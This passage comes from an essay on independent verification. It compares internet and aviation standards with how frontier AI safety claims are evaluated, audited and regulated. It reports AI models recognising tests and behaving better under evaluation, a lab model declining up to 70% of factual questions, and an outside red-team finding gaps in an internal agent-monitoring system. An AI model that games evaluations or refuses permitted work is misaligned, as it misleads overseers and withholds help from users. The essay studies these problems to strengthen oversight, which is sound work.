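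This objection has much less force against the critics of adversarial defences, because they produced altered images that fooled the defended models, rather than merely failing to get the published result. Anyone could check those images. The researchers who built twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study accepted the findings, and those who built the thirteenth never replied. It also matters less that Carlini worked on both the 2018 and the 2020 studies, because a counterexample doesn't depend on the judgement of the person who found it.

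When there is no such counterexample, a reproducer can at least show that the experiment could have given the original result. Wang and colleagues did this by running a model instructed to behave recklessly. If even this model caused no harm, the reproduction itself was probably preventing it. The check raised a warning for 44 of the 51 failed reproductions, but for only 6 of the 55 successful ones that had a comparison copy. A similar check lets a search alter an image without limit to see whether it can ever fool the model. Both test whether a clean result comes from the system or from an experiment that could not have found a problem.

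## Does third-party reproduction supply the missing independence?

Several fields already require someone other than the author to check the work. Internet engineers require a second program, written by other people. Aviation and industrial safety rules require a second person to check the first person's program. Frontier AI has proposals for similar rules, some new laws, and a few outside evaluations.

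### Two programs for an internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the specifications that let computers from different makers communicate. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out three levels for these specifications. To reach the second, a specification needed at least two "independent and interoperable implementations from different code bases" for every option and feature. A working group had to remove any feature that didn't have two.

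Bradner did not define "independent". Dusseault and Sparks (2009), in *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard*, say that different people at different organisations should write the implementations, using different code and protocol libraries. A group can relax this if it has evidence that the programs work together because the protocol is good, rather than because they share code or their programmers privately settled something that the specification leaves out. When a new protocol has only two implementations, the group should also report their "genealogy", meaning which libraries they use and where their code came from. If clarifications on a mailing list helped the programs work together, the report should mention that too.

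These are the same influences that make one team's versions fail together. But the IETF's rule is mainly a test of the document. If strangers can build working programs from it, it is probably clear enough for other strangers to use. However, two implementers who misread a sentence the same way will still produce programs that communicate with each other.

*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) later dealt with part of this problem. It merged the top two levels and added a condition that the specification has no reported errors that would stop a new program from working with existing ones. If every existing program departs from the specification in the same way, a new program that follows it will be unable to communicate with them, and somebody will have to correct the specification or the programs.

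Housley and colleagues also dropped the formal report on how well the implementations work together, since widespread use would show this. They kept the requirement for two independent implementations, and so did the draft replacement rules that the IETF was reviewing in 2026. However, Housley and colleagues report that the vast majority of specifications stayed at the first level, which doesn't usually require any implementation.

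### One database in every browser

In November 2010, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) stopped work on a proposed standard for databases inside web browsers. Hickson (2010) explains in *Web SQL Database* that the standard needed multiple independent implementations to proceed, but all the interested browser makers had used the same database engine, SQLite. Several browsers therefore agreed with each other, but they were all getting their answers from SQLite.

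The last version of the Web SQL specification required browsers to accept the same commands as SQLite 3.6.19, according to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*. This made SQLite the reference implementation, with no higher authority to check it against. Even if SQLite handled a command strangely, no test could have shown that it was wrong.

Some developers thought the W3C was being too strict. On its mailing list in 2011, Aryeh Gregor argued that people want two implementations for practical reasons, such as competition and freedom from a single supplier. SQLite was in the public domain and ran on every major operating system, so it already provided most of those benefits. He also expected one shared engine to behave more consistently than engines the browser makers wrote separately.

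Sicking (2011), a browser developer, replied that SQLite's makers didn't promise new releases would accept the same commands. Browsers needed the new releases for their security fixes, so websites could stop working whenever a browser was updated. He also didn't want to commit his browser to SQLite forever. Chrome later removed Web SQL, partly because security updates conflicted with keeping a frozen version.

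The case shows a standards body refusing to count products as separate implementations when they contained the same code. It isn't evidence that independent implementations catch shared mistakes, because neither side mentioned such mistakes. Gregor was probably right about consistency, but consistent answers from one shared engine are little evidence that the engine is correct.

### Independence inside one company

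DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, requires more independence when failure would be more serious. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 33 of them to be met "with independence", and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects, five of them with independence. Independence here means that the people who verify the software did not develop it, though they can work for the same company.

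A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to build and check this software. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, explains that for the two most demanding classes of tool, the people who developed a tool should not write its tests. But the tests check the tool against its stated requirements, so a mistake in those requirements can affect both the tool and the tests.

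IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, distinguishes independent persons, departments and organisations. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), which applies the standard to mining equipment, defines an independent person as someone separate from the work under assessment and not directly responsible for it. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for that work. The independence an assessment needs depends on how much the system has to reduce risk.

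Even an "independent organisation" can belong to the developer. According to Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a company may use its own specialists if they are separate from the main developers in management and other resources. A small company may have to look outside even for an independent person if everyone qualified worked on the system. Under the standard, independence depends on who did the work and who controls the assessor, which can't always be determined from the assessor's employer.

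Under most of these rules, no one has to check the safety requirements themselves. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) goes further by requiring assessors to judge whether those requirements are right for the planned use.

Separating people also has a drawback. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) concluded that the greatest value of verification comes from interaction between developers and verifiers. That fits Boeing's reason for not separating its software teams on the 777. A verifier who talks to the developers will understand the system better, but may also pick up their assumptions.

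Sammarco and Fries describe safety standards as collections of lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses. That is a good reason to take the rules seriously, but it doesn't measure how many faults independence prevents.

### Reproducibility as a condition of publication

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to introduce such a rule. They argue that in AI safety, contrary to the usual pattern, more important claims come with less evidence. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but a developer's conclusion that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon may come with a paragraph of prose and no test protocol.

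Their rule would cover papers that use results to argue that a powerful model is safe enough, below a dangerous threshold or adequately protected. A paper that only reported that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts would not be covered, unless it concluded that the model was therefore fit for release. Covered papers would have to list each safety claim, the material needed to check it, and how much of that material others could see.

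| Access to the evidence | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, marking criteria, model version and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Private access for a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | The claim and the reasons nobody outside can see the evidence | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

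The last row is the best part of the proposal. A developer may have good reasons to keep a test for biological weapons secret, and the rule would allow that. But the developer couldn't cite the test in a NeurIPS paper as proof that the model is safe to release.

The paper's main example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and two British bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS, published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure now observable. Yet key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, many capability tests relied on internal methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the claims that mattered for safety.

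This example also shows why reproducibility and independence need separate names. An outside institute that designs its own tests may provide better evidence than one that reruns Anthropic's, even if it can't reproduce any of the numbers in Anthropic's report. If a developer published everything needed for a rerun, a hundred teams could still repeat the same faulty test. Publishing would still be useful, because a reader could find the fault by examining the test.

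The choice of a conference limits what the rule could achieve, because developers announce most release decisions in their own reports, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that those reports cite NeurIPS research and that policymakers use published research when they write standards. That gives the conference some influence, but a company that disliked the rule could publish its safety claims elsewhere.

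In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more direct approach, in which outside auditors would use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Their proposal has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. An auditor with this access could examine the redacted parts of a risk report. But an audit that only checked whether the developer ran its tests as described, without writing new ones, would leave the tests' blind spots in place.

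### What developers promise and what the law requires

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI examined the commitments twelve AI companies had made in their published frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

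The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Internal audit is close to an independent department as IEC 61508 uses the term, so most of these companies had not promised even independence within the company.

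Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from practice. A company can invite outside evaluators without having promised to, or break a promise to invite them. But a commitment, unlike a voluntary invitation, lets outsiders notice when the company stops inviting evaluators.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the developer searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

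California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. As enacted in 2025, the law also requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any.

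The European code therefore comes closer to requiring an outside check, but only for companies that sign it, and with a potentially large exception if qualified evaluators are scarce. California's law mainly lets the public find out whether a check took place. The value of either also depends on what the outside evaluator does, since a report can use "external evaluation" to mean rerunning the developer's tests or writing new ones.

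### When outsiders have tested the models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at choosing which instructions to follow when they conflicted, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

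This exchange provided more independence than a rerun would have, because each company brought tests that the other had not designed and had a commercial reason to notice a competitor's faults. The reports also contained findings unfavourable to each company's own models, so neither was simply an attack on a rival.

Both companies could still overlook the same danger, because they train similar kinds of models and study similar risks. They tested models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect the original release decisions. Each company also knew its own models much better than the other's, so a difference between two models' results could partly reflect how well the tests suited each model.

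Outsiders have found problems in a developer's safeguards as well as its models. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents internally.

These examples show that outsiders can find useful information, but not how much of it was new to the developer or how many flaws both parties missed. Measuring that would require models with known flaws, as in the experiments on faulty code.

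### Reasons to keep evaluation in-house

A developer's staff can examine a model in ways that outsiders usually can't. They can look at its training data, internal workings and unfinished versions, and can test it without the safeguards used in the public version. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which argues that rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, in which an auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. By that standard, often only in-house teams can do a rigorous audit.

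The developer's own staff can also work faster, since they may have been testing the system for months. An evaluator who joins a week before release has to learn how the system works and get the tests running in that week. As the failed replications showed, people who don't know a system well can run an experiment incorrectly and conclude that the claim it tests is false.

Sharing the materials needed for reproduction also creates a security risk. A collection of prompts that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is dangerous, and every additional organisation that holds it could leak it. The same is true of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Controlled access reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

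The developer may also employ most of the people who know how to test the newest models. An independent evaluator without their skill could miss an obvious flaw, and the clean result might reassure the public more than it should.

These are strong reasons for a developer to run its own tests and for giving outsiders better access, but weaker reasons to rely on in-house tests alone. An outside check is useful if it finds problems that the developer's tests missed, even if it is less thorough overall.

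Suppose a developer's main evaluation misses 20% of dangerous flaws, and the developer can add either a second in-house team or outside evaluators. On its own, the in-house team would miss only 10% of all dangerous flaws, but because its members think like their colleagues, it would miss 40% of the flaws that the main evaluation missed. The outsiders have limited access, so they would miss 30% of all dangerous flaws, whether or not the main evaluation found them.

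| Who does the check | Flaws missed alone | Flaws missed together with the main evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Second in-house team | 10% | 8% |
| Outside team | 30% | 6% |

With these invented numbers, the outsiders are the better addition even though they are three times as likely to miss a flaw. They would be the worse addition if limited access made them miss more than 40% of flaws. A developer can therefore make outside evaluators less useful than its own staff by giving them too little time or information, and then cite their poor results as a reason not to invite them.

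### What outsiders still share with the developer

An outside team may depend on the developer in ways that its affiliation doesn't reveal, most commonly for access. The developer usually decides which version of a model the evaluators see, for how long, and with which safeguards. If it then changes the model before release, their results describe a different version from the one released. If the developer shows them only parts of a risk report, they can't find mistakes in the rest.

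Third parties depend less on a developer's cooperation when they have a legal right to access. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, so a developer can't prevent an evaluation simply by declining to cooperate. The Commission still needs people with the skill to carry out the evaluation.

Money can have a similar effect, because an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid conclusions that would end the relationship. Paid evaluators are not necessarily dishonest, and companies routinely pay for their own financial audits. But under IEC 61508, an in-house assessor's independence depends on whether it is separate from the developers in management and resources. By the same test, an outside company that relies on the developer for its income might be less independent than a well-protected department inside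 the developer.

Outsiders also borrow benchmarks, and an error in a benchmark's answer key will affect every team that uses it. How teams count results can matter as much as the questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, which found that differences in reported attack success rates often come from measurement choices rather than from the attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts. A team that counts each attempt separately will report 2%, while a team that makes 100 independent attempts at each request and counts a single success as a break will report about 87%. Two teams that both report 2% agree on the model and the counting rule, but that rule may be the wrong one for judging an attacker who can keep trying.

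Outside evaluators may also use a language model to mark the answers. That model may make the same mistakes as the tested model, even when the two models come from different companies.

The hardest problem to escape is that the model may recognize when it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behavior accordingly. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would pass the developer's tests, a competitor's and a regulator's. Even if all three evaluators were honest and worked separately, their agreement would have a common cause. Choosing another evaluator would help only if its tests were harder to recognize or if it looked at something other than the model's behavior in tests.

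The IETF's idea of a genealogy could help readers see these connections. An evaluation report could state who wrote the questions, answer key and marking program, which model judged the replies, who funded the work, and who chose the model version. The inventory that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would include some of this information, but they designed it to show whether others can check a claim. A genealogy would also show which parts of two evaluations share an origin.

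Outside evaluation can still be useful when it isn't fully independent. Adversarial defences failed under outside tests even though the critics often used the developers' own code, models and data. Sharing something with the developer matters to the extent that it can hide the flaw the evaluator is looking for. Evaluators lose little by using the developer's model to search for an input that breaks it, but they could miss that input if they adopt the developer's beliefs about which inputs to try.

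### Ranking reproductions by what they leave shared

Suppose safe systems always pass a developer's evaluation, and 10% of unsafe ones pass too. Of those ten percentage points, two come from a faulty marking program, five from questions that never trigger the flaw, and three from models that behave well because they recognise the test. Suppose also that the developer has reported its results honestly and that the system passes every further check.

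| Check added to the developer's evaluation | What remains shared | Unsafe systems that still pass | Evidence in favour of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rerun | Code, questions, answer key and type of test | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| New code on the same data | Questions, answer key and type of test | 8% | 12.5 to 1 |
| New tests with new code | Type of test | 4% | 25 to 1 |
| New tests and a different kind of evidence | Any assumption that both kinds need | 2% | 50 to 1 |

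The new code corrects the marking. The new tests are assumed to catch four of the five points that the old questions missed. The different kind of evidence, such as a study of the model's internal workings or its behavior in ordinary use, catches two of the three points due to models that recognize tests. All of these figures are invented, but the order should hold more widely because each row replaces something that the row above leaves in place.

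A rerun adds nothing here because the developer is honest and careful. In other cases, it could expose a mistyped number, a result chosen as the best of twenty runs, or an invented result. It also gives the next team a starting point for changing one thing at a time. Doing that could have explained why two teams got different scores on the same physics benchmark.

Running new code on the same data is a good check when marking is complicated, as with mathematical expressions that have many correct forms, but it does little to show whether the questions are too easy or the model has seen them before.

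New tests are usually the most worthwhile check on a safety claim, because the claim covers situations that the developer's tests may never have reached. The people who write them should start from the harm they want to prevent rather than the developer's list of tests. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could do this without Anthropic's prompts if it had enough access to the model. A different result is harder to interpret, however, because the new tests may measure something else. This matters less if the tests elicit a specific dangerous output that anyone can examine.

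A different kind of evidence should rank highest only if it rests on different assumptions. A proof and a set of tests based on the same specification would not meet that condition. Evidence from ordinary use can also share a weakness with evaluations if the people monitoring that use recognise only the dangers the evaluators already thought of.

The work's place in this order does not depend on whether an outsider does it. If the developer is honest, an in-house team that writes new tests without seeing the old ones will usually add more evidence than an outside team that reruns the old tests. But if the developer's honesty is in doubt, the in-house team's result has the same weakness as the original, and the outside team's rerun may be worth more.
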